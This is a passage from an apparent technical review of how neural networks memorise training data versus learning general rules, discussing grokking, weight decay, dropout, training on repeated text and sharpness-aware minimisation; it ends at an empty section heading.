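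To test this, they put a unique document number in front of every training passage and trained a model with 125 million weights, which memorised the text faster. Part of the gain came from enlarging the vocabulary to make room for the numbers, which sped up memorisation even when no passage contained them, but using the numbers sped it up further. Across models of 125 million to 13 billion weights, larger models memorised faster and memorised more of the text before their performance on held-back text began to worsen.

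In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers repeatedly on mixtures of text datasets. The models memorised each dataset in a distinct burst, and the bursts came in a consistent order. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help on unseen data, while complex ones did not. When data had weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorised it later than smaller ones, which Panwar and colleagues call "overthinking".

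The models memorised one of the patterned datasets, a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText, before random strings of digits. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), a master's thesis that Panwar supervised, reproduced this with 250 sequences of each kind. But when the random strings used 1,000 or 10,000 different symbols instead of ten digits, the model memorised them faster than WikiText. The larger vocabularies made each symbol a better identifier but did not make the strings more regular, so a preference for patterns cannot explain the reversal.

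A second experiment in the thesis separates the usefulness of an identifier from the amount of information in the text. It used 2,000 sequences, each with a random opening that the model could use to recall a random continuation. Every opening contained 240 bits, spread over 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 4 in one version and over 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 in another. The version with the 1,024-token vocabulary was the fastest to memorise, although its openings were the shortest. With a vocabulary of 4, two sequences match at any given position a quarter of the time, so a model must combine ten tokens to identify a sequence as reliably as with two from the larger vocabulary.

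This result did not carry over to ordinary prose. When Álvarez Lucendo inserted unique tokens into natural text, he found no detectable change in the speed of memorisation, whereas Tirumala and colleagues did find one with document numbers. His explanation is that a passage of prose already contains many cues that identify it, so one more adds little.

### The size of the starting weights

In a transformer, token embeddings start as random vectors, so they can serve as identifiers from the first step of training. How well they do so seems to depend on their size.

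In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on two tasks at once. Every input contained a number from 21 to 120 followed by two operation symbols, plus other numbers that served as noise. If the operations came from the set 11 to 20, the answer was the sum of all three numbers, so 50 followed by 12 and 15 gave 77. If they came from the set 1 to 10, the answer was a number drawn at random for that combination, which the network could only memorise. The researchers held back every addition input that paired operations 11 and 13, to test whether the network had learned to add.

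The starting weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the layer's width and γ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. For a layer 256 units wide, the standard deviations are about 0.19, 0.06 and 0.01, and the middle setting is a common default. At γ = 0.3, training loss fell at almost the same rate for the sums and the random answers, and loss on the held-back sums hardly moved, so the network was memorising the sums as well. At γ = 0.8, loss on the training sums and the held-back sums fell together, well ahead of loss on the random answers.

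The embeddings of the networks with small starting weights suggest why. The embeddings of the addition symbols soon fell into order, with 11 closer to 12 than to 20. Those of the memory symbols stayed nearly parallel, so the network could hardly tell them apart. Yao and colleagues derive this from the early gradients in a simplified network. When the weights are small, the embedding of a symbol s changes at a rate of approximately

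r (P − U) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ

where r is how common s is, P is the distribution of right answers over all inputs that contain s, U gives every token equal probability, and W₁ and W₂ are the later weights. Replacing operation 11 with 20 raises every answer by 9, so the two symbols have different P and move apart. The answers for the memory symbols are random, so all of those symbols have nearly the same P and receive the same push.

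The researchers also trained GPT-2 from small starting weights on a mixture of simple children's stories and logic puzzles with worked solutions. Loss fell faster on the puzzles, but this is weaker evidence because the puzzles are computer-generated and much more formulaic than the stories, which would make them easier to predict whatever the scale of the starting weights.

### Longer contexts and larger embeddings

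A network can also memorise because it has learned most of its training data too early. Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) call this unequal learning in *Learning Is Not A Race* and demonstrate it with a copying task. Each string begins with a random letter, followed by 50 characters of padding, a marker, and the first letter again, which the network has to predict. In 80% of strings, the padding repeats the next letter of the alphabet, so a string that starts with g is padded with h. In the other 20%, the padding is random. The network can solve every string by copying the first letter, whereas shifting a padding letter back by one works only on the 80%.

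Their four-layer transformers reached perfect training accuracy in every setting and perfect test accuracy on strings with regular padding. On test strings with random padding, accuracy fell as the researchers lengthened the context by packing more strings into each input. They reduced the number of inputs per training step to match, so each step still used the same strings. Enlarging the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to as many as 4,096 lowered average accuracy only slightly but made the results much more erratic. With about eight strings per input and the largest embeddings, the worst of ten runs did no better than guessing among 26 letters.

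The loss curves show how this happens. The networks fitted the regular strings within the first pass through the data, by reading the padding. After that, only the strings with random padding produced any gradient. A network could fit these by switching to copying the first letter, or by memorising each string from its random padding. Longer contexts provide more random padding to identify each string, and larger embeddings have more room to store what is memorised. Once memorisation has brought the loss to zero, no gradient remains to move the network towards copying. The cow and camel networks of Bayat and colleagues got stuck in the same way, with backgrounds in place of padding.

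Yang and colleagues' remedies slow early learning. One raises the learning rate gradually from a low start. The other adds a term to the loss that stops the network from becoming very confident on some tokens long before others. Transformers trained this way learned general solutions to several tasks on which standard training had failed.

### Model size

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are worse at finding rules, as we would expect if spare capacity encouraged memorisation. The largest experiment suggests the opposite.

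Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with a small artificial task mixed in. In one version of the task, the model compared two symbols according to a hidden ordering of 100 symbols, and in another it added them in modular arithmetic. Each version had 10,000 possible examples. The researchers kept half for testing and varied how often the other half appeared in training, from about 1,000 examples per step to one every ten steps.

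Larger models learned the task even when it appeared less often in the training data. They answered the held-back pairs correctly as well as the training pairs, so they had learned the rule. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was fairly common.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. In a simplified linear network that they can solve exactly, a network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the largest product of frequency and strength. The network learns a little of a rare task's feature from each example, but if it is too narrow, updates from the common tasks erase that progress before the next example arrives. A wider network can learn the common tasks fully, after which they produce little gradient, so what it learns from the rare task persists and accumulates.

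The language models behaved similarly. With 100 comparison examples added at every hundredth step, the larger models retained more of what they had learned from one batch to the next. In a model with 20 million weights, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the comparison task, with a spread of 0.09, so it disturbed the relevant neurons at random. In a model with a billion weights, the average was close to zero and the spread was 0.02. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made the task harder to learn. Retaining individual examples for longer thus helped the larger models find the rule that connects them.

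Barron and White (2025) found the reverse in *Too Big to Think*. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and factual recall, both written out character by character. The smaller models extended the arithmetic to unseen cases but could not memorise the facts, while the larger ones memorised the facts but failed on the unseen arithmetic. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' models had to learn the rule alongside a vast amount of other text, where extra width should help most, and were tested on pairs that used the same 100 symbols as the training pairs. Barron and White's models learned only simple synthetic material and were tested on extrapolation.

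### Memorised facts that form a map

Even when a network has only arbitrary facts to memorise, it may store them in a form that it can use to answer other questions. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central node. The nodes have arbitrary names, so no link can be inferred from the others, and the network has to memorise each one.

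The training data listed every link in both directions. For some paths, the network also learned to produce the whole route from the centre when given the outermost node. It was then tested on outermost nodes whose full routes were not in the training data. The first step is the hardest, because many paths leave the centre and only one leads to the right end. Finding that step seems to require tracing the path back from the outermost node, link by link.

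Suppose the network stores the links in a lookup table. If Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the table scores v as a neighbour of u by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where the matrix W holds one term for every link. The embeddings are random keys that contain no information about the graph. To get from the end of a path to its first step, the network would have to chain as many as ten lookups inside a single prediction, with no credit for getting some of them right. Theory and earlier experiments both suggest that the time needed to learn such a chain grows exponentially with its length.

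Transformers nevertheless learned it. After training on the links of graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and on the first steps of 75% of the paths, they predicted the first steps of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. Mamba, a sequence model with a different design, also succeeded.

The explanation lies in the embeddings, which were no longer arbitrary. Nodes on the same path had moved close together, including nodes that never appeared side by side in the training data. In its simplest form, this kind of storage needs no separate table:

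score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

To find the first step, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most similar to that of the outermost node, which replaces ten lookups with one comparison. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, networks could still memorise the links of small graphs, but they failed to find paths.

The map also formed in networks trained only on single links, so the path-finding exercises did not create it. A little further training on first steps was then enough for these networks to reach high accuracy on unseen paths. The map still formed in wide networks without weight decay or dropout, so regularisation was not necessary. A lookup table was easier to find. On one small graph, a wide network could form one in two steps of gradient descent, while the map took about 100. For sparse graphs like the path-star, the map is not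 much more compact than the table, whether measured in bits or by weight norm.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the graph's adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere. A² counts the two-step routes between nodes, and Aˡ counts the l-step routes. Each multiplication by A scales every eigenvector's contribution by its eigenvalue. If one eigenvector has eigenvalue 2 and another has eigenvalue 1, the first outweighs the second by 64 to 1 in A⁶. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe how nodes connect over long distances. In a minimal network with one layer of embeddings, training on single links left mostly these eigenvectors, even when the embeddings had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. It is not yet known why deeper networks, which could use a lookup table, also tend towards the map.

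So far the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and results on comparable reasoning in natural language are mixed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the map to have drawbacks. It allows only approximate retrieval of links, so a network may output links that do not exist. Because each embedding takes part in many facts, it may be hard to change or delete one fact without affecting others.

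## Weight decay, dropout and the cost of storing examples one by one

Researchers have used grokking, a network's delayed switch from memorising examples to applying a general rule, to test the idea that weight decay discourages memorisation by penalising the weights needed to store examples.

### The original grokking experiment

Power and colleagues found their most extreme case with division modulo 97, which undoes multiplication. For example, 13 ÷ 50 is 41, because 41 × 50 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting embeddings, on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training answers right in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly moved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around step 1,000,000. The loss on that half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then began to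 fall.

The delay grows as the training data shrinks. On a similar task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, and each percentage point less lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the delay five to eight times as long.

Power and colleagues also tried changes to training on this task, including dropout, added noise and different learning rates. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other changes.

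### Why a rule can cost less than a lookup

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so a network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

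Suppose a network contains a lookup and a general rule that both give the right answers on the training set. If the rule needs less weight norm to produce the same scores, gradient descent can shrink the weights without changing the scores by strengthening the rule and weakening the lookup. It can therefore keep making progress long after training accuracy reaches 100%. The switch to the rule comes late because the network learns the lookup faster.

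The cost of the lookup grows with the dataset, because every new example needs storing. The cost of the rule stays the same, because the rule already gives the right answer for new examples. To see where they cross, suppose that a lookup neuron needs a squared norm of 2 to give its example a confident answer, and that the general rule needs 1,600 in total to give equally confident answers:

| Training examples | Squared norm of the lookup | Squared norm of the rule |
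|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,882 | 3,764 | 1,600 |

Weight decay penalises the lookup less than the rule below 800 examples, and more above 800. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 800. This would explain why stronger weight decay did not change the point at which Jermyn's toy networks switched from storing examples to learning features.

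Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113, with one-layer transformers. They measured the norm needed for pure memorisation by training networks on random labels. For the rule, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the known general solution. For a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm the more examples they had to store, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on the size of the dataset. The norm needed varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising networks did.

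The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table dropped from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Close to the threshold, the lookup and the rule need about the same weight norm, and a network might learn a mixture of the two. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with partial accuracy on unseen sums, including one with 83%.

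This account doesn't explain why the network in Power and colleagues' division run switched to the rule without weight decay. They also found that pulling the weights back towards their starting values helped generalisation, though less than pulling them towards zero. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own, which weight decay adds to.

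A small 2026 experiment, *How does memorization affect l2?*, appears to contradict the claim that storing more examples takes a larger weight norm. It trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on between 50 and 25,600 random inputs with random labels. The weight norm grew more during training as the number of examples rose to about 3,200, then grew less as the number rose further. The post suggests that this peak marks the network's capacity, which it roughly estimates at 5,000 labels, and that examples beyond that capacity pull the weights in conflicting directions.

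This result is weak evidence against Varma and colleagues' claim, because they compared networks that gave equally confident answers, whereas every run here stopped after 1,000 steps, whether or not the network had fitted its examples. The experiment does show that a small weight norm does not prove that a network has memorised little, since the network may have failed to fit its data.

### What weight decay does to a lookup neuron

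The optimiser in most of these experiments was AdamW. It applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and so researchers call this decoupled weight decay. Each step updates a weight w by

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The optimiser keeps running averages of the weight's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size. If the penalty were part of the loss instead, its gradient would go through the same division, and weights with large gradients would shrink less.

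Power and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 1, so weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that receives no gradient halves in about 690 steps. A lookup neuron that responds to one example receives gradient only from that example. As long as the correct answer depends on the neuron, this gradient counteracts the decay. Once a general rule produces the same answer with confidence, the gradient fades and the neuron's weights shrink.

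The lookup neurons built by hand earlier, with their threshold of 0.9, are especially fragile. If the stored vector shrinks by 10% and the threshold stays fixed, the neuron stops firing even for the example it stores. At a shrinkage of 0.1% per step, this takes about 105 steps.

### What dropout does to a lookup neuron

Dropout with probability q replaces the output h of each neuron, at each training step, by

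h_new = r h / (1 − q)

where r is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − q keeps the average output the same. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

Suppose that a single neuron supplies the whole score for one sum modulo 97, and that dropout removes it in one step out of ten (q = 0.1). When the neuron is missing, the network gives all 97 answers equal probability, and the loss is 4.57. The average loss on that example cannot fall below about 0.46, however large the neuron's weights become. With three copies of the neuron, all three are missing in only one step out of a thousand, and the minimum drops to about 0.005. But the network would need three copies for every example it stores, whereas spare neurons for a general rule lower the minimum loss on all the examples at once.

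Dropout can make a network use more neurons to memorise an example, but it doesn't prevent memorisation, and a large network may have plenty of neurons to spare. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained image classifiers with a tenth of the labels randomised, and found that they could still fit the false labels under ordinary dropout. It proposes a variant called example-tied dropout, which reserves certain neurons for each training example and switches all of these off after training. This confined most of the memorisation to the reserved neurons. Switching them off also made the networks fail on some correctly labelled images, mostly ambiguous or unusual ones that they could only get right by memorising.

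### Finding the memorising neurons

In ordinary grokking experiments, a memorised lookup table and the general rule give the same answers on the training set, so it is hard to tell which one produced an answer. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) separated them by putting random labels on 35% of the training sums. The task was addition modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. A network has to memorise the false labels to reproduce them, so its accuracy on those sums can be compared with its accuracy on the held-back sums, which requires the general rule.

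Without regularisation, a network with 500 hidden neurons reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the false ones, and still got nearly all the held-out sums right.

The researchers could tell which neurons did what because they knew what the general rule looks like in this network. Each neuron squares its input, and a neuron that takes part in the rule computes

h = [cos(2πka/97 + α) + cos(2πkb/97 + β)]²

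where a and b are the numbers to add, k is the neuron's frequency, and α and β are arbitrary shifts. Multiplying out the square gives several terms, including cos(2πk(a + b)/97 + α + β), which depends only on the sum. The neuron's output weight for each possible answer c is proportional to cos(2πkc/97 + α + β). The product of these two cosines contains the term

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97)

in which the shifts have cancelled. All the other terms keep their arbitrary shifts and average out over many neurons. For 50 + 60 and the right answer, 13, a + b − c is 97, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency and the neurons' contributions add up. For a wrong answer, such as 14, the cosines differ from one frequency to another and largely cancel.

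Neurons that belong to the rule therefore have weights that follow a regular wave. Doshi and colleagues measured this by splitting each neuron's weights into frequencies and calculating

IPR = (sum of P²) / (sum of P)²

where P is the strength of each frequency. This inverse participation ratio is 1 if a single frequency accounts for everything, and about 0.01 if all 97 contribute equally. In the unregularised network, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

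The researchers removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network stopped reproducing the false labels but still got the true training sums and the held-back sums right. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, it got the held-back sums wrong but still reproduced the false labels. The memorising rule and the general rule used largely separate sets of neurons.

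### Three ways of suppressing the false labels

Weight decay turned memorising neurons into generalising ones. With weight decay set to λ = 5, the network reproduced only some of the false labels. At λ = 15 it reproduced almost none, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its accuracy on held-out sums reached 100%. When it did not reproduce a false label, it usually output the true sum. At a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 5 shrinks every weight by 5% per step and λ = 15 by 15%, far more than in Power and colleagues' experiments. At λ = 20 the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank almost to zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with certain activation functions, including the square used here, and with optimisers that rescale the gradient.

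The strength of weight decay mattered here, although it did not affect Varma and colleagues' threshold. The labels probably explain the difference. When the labels are true, the rule can replace the lookup without reducing accuracy, so even weak decay can shift the network to the rule given enough time. The rule cannot reproduce false labels, so removing the neurons that store them increases the training loss, and decay has to be strong enough to outweigh that increase.

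Dropout had a similar effect on the neurons. The rule modulo 97 needs only 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can use about ten neurons for each, and dropping one at random does little damage. A lookup table of memorised examples has no spare neurons to make up for the loss. With too much dropout, the network could neither learn the rule nor memorise all the labels.

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output using its mean and spread over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned weight. The memorising neurons were still there after training, but their learned weights were small, so they barely affected the answer. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, also reduced memorisation without any explicit regularisation.

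Of the three methods, only weight decay carried over well to other designs. It fully stopped one-layer transformers and three-layer networks from memorising false labels. Dropout mostly prevented these networks from learning either the rule or the labels, and with batch normalisation they learned the rule but still memorised false labels.

### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared regularisers on false labels in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, a response to Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. They argued that networks trained on real data mostly do something other than memorise.

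To see which examples a network learns first, they trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. With real images, the networks consistently got the same examples right and the same ones wrong, which suggests that the easy examples fit a shared pattern. With random inputs, all the examples were about equally hard. In another test, they gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the false labels.

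Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser, which Zhang and colleagues had left at default settings, and compared how well the network fitted random labels with how well it classified real images. Dropout was best at hindering memorisation without reducing accuracy on real images, especially when combined with training on deliberately altered images. Weight decay was less effective, whereas Doshi and colleagues found the reverse in their deeper networks.

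In these experiments the network learned the pattern before it memorised examples, whereas in grokking it memorises first. The order seems to depend on how quickly a network can learn the pattern. Colours and textures that distinguish ships from frogs immediately improve a network's predictions on thousands of images, but the waves that solve modular addition help only once many neurons have formed them. For this reason, Varma and colleagues treat how quickly a solution is learned as separate from how large its weights must be. In their simplified simulation, grokking disappeared when the rule was as quick to learn as the lookup, because the network then used the rule from the start.

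### Language models that reread the same text

Developers have usually trained large language models on so much text that each passage appears only once or a few times. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers may increasingly have to train models on the same text repeatedly, which makes memorisation more likely.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme version of this problem, with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the text helped at first and then made the model worse on held-out text. A model with 1.4 billion weights also did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the best number of passes for its size.

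They then tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together. These settings worked best:

| Weights in the model | Passes through the text | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models were always better. The loss on held-back text followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of weights in billions, so an infinitely large model should reach 3.43. The best loss with standard settings was 3.75. Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.43 raises the geometric mean of the probability a model gives to the right next token from about 2.4% to 3.2%. The 1.4-billion-weight model alone did as well as standard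 training would with about 2.1 times as much text.

These models have ample capacity to memorise their training text. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, and at that rate 1.4 billion weights could store about 25 bits for every training token. At a loss of 3.43, each token contains about 5 bits that the model cannot predict, so such a model could in principle store the whole text five times over.

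*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports similar results for training on repeated text. Models that predict text token by token improved steadily as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and the usual setting of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting.

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs opened a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), to train the best possible language model on 100 million tokens. The starting entry had 2.7 billion weights, 27 for every token, and used a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout of 0.1. Without strong regularisation, a model this size did worse than one with 1.4 billion weights, but with heavy weight decay it did better, and dropout improved it further. Q Labs recorded a loss of 3.402, and a day later reshuffling the text before each pass lowered it to 3.376.

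### When memorising more is better

The largest gains came from combining several models. Kim and colleagues trained models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their scores for each next token. The group did best when each model had roughly twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as was best for a model used alone, even though each model then overfitted more. Kim and colleagues suggest that models that overfit more learn useful features of the text that differ from one model to another. Mistakes due to memorising probably also differ between models and partly cancel in the average.

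The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size is 3.17, which standard training would need about five times as much text to match. Five models of 1.4 billion weights each performed as well as standard training would with 3.75 times as much text. By March 2026, the Slowrun contest had reached a factor of ten with a group of models that had 1.8 billion weights each and 18 billion in total. Weight decay accounts for only part of these gains.

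Heavy weight decay also did not always help. When Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the text and combining models improved the results, but weight decay did not.

### Is the smaller norm what helps?

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo et al., 2023) argues that weight decay works mainly by changing how training proceeds, and that the size of the final weights matters little. If so, weight decay may not help these models by penalising lookups heavily.

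Their evidence on repeated data comes from image classifiers, which they trained with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates. They then lowered the learning rate to the same small value for all the networks. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that had started with a large learning rate made fewer errors on new images, so the final norm could not explain the difference.

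They propose that the noise in stochastic gradient descent explains it. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the loss approaches zero. The gradients of individual examples then vanish, and with them the noise that comes from using a few examples at a time. Weight decay stops the loss from getting that low, so the noise continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, on average, training then behaves as if it were minimising

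L + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ is the size of the noise and J measures how strongly the network's outputs change when its weights change. The last term favours solutions that are less sensitive to their weights. In line with this, sensitivity fell as the product ηλ rose, and networks with the same product had similar test errors even when η and λ differed. On one set of images, the best product was about 0.005.

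Learning rate and weight decay also act together in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), where raising the learning rate and adding an explicit norm penalty almost removed the effect of the starting weights' size on test accuracy.

A smaller norm is an even weaker explanation for the benefit of weight decay in language models that see each text only once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. It did not overfit even without weight decay, yet weight decay slightly lowered its training loss. Their explanation is that AdamW moves the weights by roughly the same distance at each step, whatever their size. If the norm halves, the same step changes the weights' direction twice as much, so shrinking the weights is like raising the learning rate. When they trained a model without weight decay and adjusted the learning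 rate to compensate, the loss followed the same curve as with weight decay. This worked with 32-bit numbers, but in a common 16-bit format the run without weight decay broke down partway through.

These results don't settle what happens when language models are trained on repeated text. Preventing memorisation could not have helped the GPT-2 model, and the image classifiers were trained with a different optimiser. Kim and colleagues' settings are compatible with the view that the product of weight decay and learning rate matters. From their smallest model to their largest, the best weight decay rises fourfold, but the product stays between 0.0024 and 0.0048. But Doshi and colleagues saw memorising neurons disappear under weight decay, so it does remove lookups, at least in small networks. Both effects could occur in the same model. One could test this by training on repeated text without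 weight decay, adjusting the learning rate to compensate, and checking whether the model still overfits.

### A speculative recipe for larger models

Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which is labelled speculative, proposes taking the combination of oversized models and heavy regularisation much further. Language models can memorise pages of text after one reading but still make elementary mistakes, while people forget almost all the exact wording and generalise better. Gwern suggests that the human brain generalises well because it has a vast number of connections relative to the amount of data it learns from, and that artificial networks could do so in the same way.

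The recipe is to train a model with trillions of weights for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with heavy regularisation and a learning rate that repeatedly rises to very high values. The high learning rate is meant to push the weights out of solutions that depend on memorised detail. This could happen as in the background section's one-weight example, where a weight moves away from a minimum if the curvature there exceeds 2/η. Gwern expects such a model to perform poorly until late in training, to memorise little, and to resist inputs designed to fool it. The proposed test measures its performance on arithmetic and small images, including hard and deliberately misleading cases.

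The experiments on repeated text support part of this idea, because very large models generalised better than smaller ones once weight decay was strong enough. But the largest models had only a few billion weights, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the benefit of size was already levelling off. The experiments also used a smoothly declining learning rate, so they provide little evidence about repeated jumps to high values. In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks learned the rule only at learning rates within a roughly tenfold range.

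## Sharpness-aware training and other ways to find flat solutions

Weight decay penalises large weights. Other methods look for flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Weights that must be set precisely can hold more information about the training data, including details that identify single examples, so flat solutions should have less room for memorising.

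### The case for flat solutions

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, trace the first penalty on sharpness to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. In 1997 they linked flat minima to minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The one-weight loss from the background section, L(w) = ½Sw², shows the connection. If a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable and the curvature S is 1, the weight can lie anywhere within 0.1 of the minimum. With S = 100 it has to lie within 0.01, so writing it down takes one more decimal digit, or about 3.3 more bits.

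The sorted line built by hand earlier fits this argument well, because its hinges have to fall between examples only 0.001 apart. The lookup with one neuron per example fits it less well, because each neuron still detects its example when its weights are slightly wrong. A later section covers whether flatness separates memorising rules from general ones in trained networks.

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from work on batch size, the number of examples used to estimate each gradient. Keskar and colleagues, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), found that large batches worsened performance on new data by up to 5% and produced markedly sharper solutions. They suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones.

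*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy gap between small and large batches more simply to the smaller number of updates that large batches give. With 50,000 training images, one pass gives about 390 updates at a batch size of 128, but only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can close the gap completely, and other researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

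Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, using either stochastic gradient descent or a noise-free method that estimates curvature to choose its steps. The noise-free method reached deeper, more isolated minima, where the networks did worse on new images. But those minima had much lower training loss, so the networks may have trained too far. When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its best test loss, the two methods did about equally well.

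### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss. It tries to minimise

max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ε is a list of changes to the weights and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The radius limits the combined size of all the changes, so each weight moves very little. In a network with a million weights and ρ = 0.05, a common setting, the typical change per weight is 0.00005.

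Finding the worst ε exactly would be too slow, so SAM treats the loss near w as a straight slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w)

Among all changes of length ρ, the one that raises this estimate most points along the gradient:

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

SAM then needs the gradient of L(w + ε̂). Because ε̂ itself depends on w, the exact gradient includes an extra term that involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues leave this term out to save time, and in an early experiment including it made the results worse. Each training step is then as follows:

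1. Take a batch of examples and compute the gradient g₀ at the current weights w.
2. Compute ε̂ = ρ g₀ / ‖g₀‖.
3. Move temporarily to w + ε̂ and compute a second gradient, g₁, on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and update it with the second gradient: w_new = w − ηg₁.

A step needs two gradients instead of one, so it takes about twice as long as an ordinary step.

In the background section's one-weight example, moving 0.1 from the minimum raised the loss by 0.5 at a curvature of 100 and by 0.005 at a curvature of 1. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's objective is therefore lower at the flat minimum, and would still be lower if the loss there were slightly above zero.

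SAM's update rule also lets it settle near the flat minimum but not the sharp one. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the weight is 0.02 away from the sharp minimum. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM uses the slope at 0.12, which is 12 instead of 2, and overshoots to −0.1. The next step takes it to 0.1, and it keeps jumping between these two points, where the loss is 0.5. Around the flat minimum, the jumps shrink to about 0.0005 either side, and the loss is practically zero.

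With several weights, the second gradient also differs from the first in direction. Suppose the slope is 1 along each of two weights, and the curvature is 1 along the first and 10 along the second. Moving both weights uphill by 0.1 raises the slopes to 1.1 and 2. SAM's update is therefore twice as large as usual along the sharply curved direction and only 10% larger along the other. In symbols, g₁ ≈ g₀ + Hε̂, where H is the Hessian.

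### When the radius is too large

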